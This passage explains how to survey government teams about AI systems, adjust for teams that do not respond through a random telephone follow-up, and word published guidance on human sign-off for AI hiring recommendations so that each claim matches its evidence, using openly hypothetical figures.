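Respondents could also answer any question with "not measured", "not known" or "cannot disclose". Das and colleagues recommend that public inventories distinguish between kinds of missing answers, because a blank could mean any of these. The collector would keep earlier versions of each answer, so next year's form adds to the record instead of replacing it.

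Suppose that 90 teams have answered after two reminders, and the teams behind 60 other systems have not. The collector picks 30 of those 60 systems at random and passes the list to a university, which phones each team several times and promises to keep its name confidential. The university reaches 24 of the 30 teams.

| | Answered the form | Answered by telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Measured an improvement | 36 | 4 |
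| Measured no difference | 22 | 8 |
| Measured a worse result | 5 | 3 |
| Never measured | 27 | 9 |
| Total | 90 | 24 |

The forms and follow-up telephone calls together suggest that teams measured an improvement from sign-off in 44 of 150 systems, or 29%. The forms reported 36 improvements. The calls found four more among the 30 systems in the follow-up, which count as eight because each of those systems represents two whose teams had not responded. Using only the 63 teams that reported a measurement on the forms would give a misleading figure of 57%. If all six teams that the university never reached had also measured an improvement, the estimate would be 37%. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to roughly 21% to 46%.

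The published guidance can then match its wording to the evidence behind it:

| Evidence | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| One volunteered case, with documents | "At least one ministry requires an official to approve AI hiring recommendations." |
| Twelve volunteered cases | "Twelve ministries reported fewer complaints after introducing sign-off. We do not know how many others tried it." |
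| The random sample with telephone follow-up | "We estimate that between 21% and 46% of registered systems with sign-off recorded an improvement. This does not show that sign-off caused it." |
| Several registered comparisons, all published | "Across eight planned comparisons, offices with sign-off received an average of 3% fewer complaints than similar offices without it." |

The result in the last row is invented, and an average close to zero would deserve the same prominence. Every row should put the limitation right beside the finding, so that an official who copies the finding into a briefing also copies the limitation.
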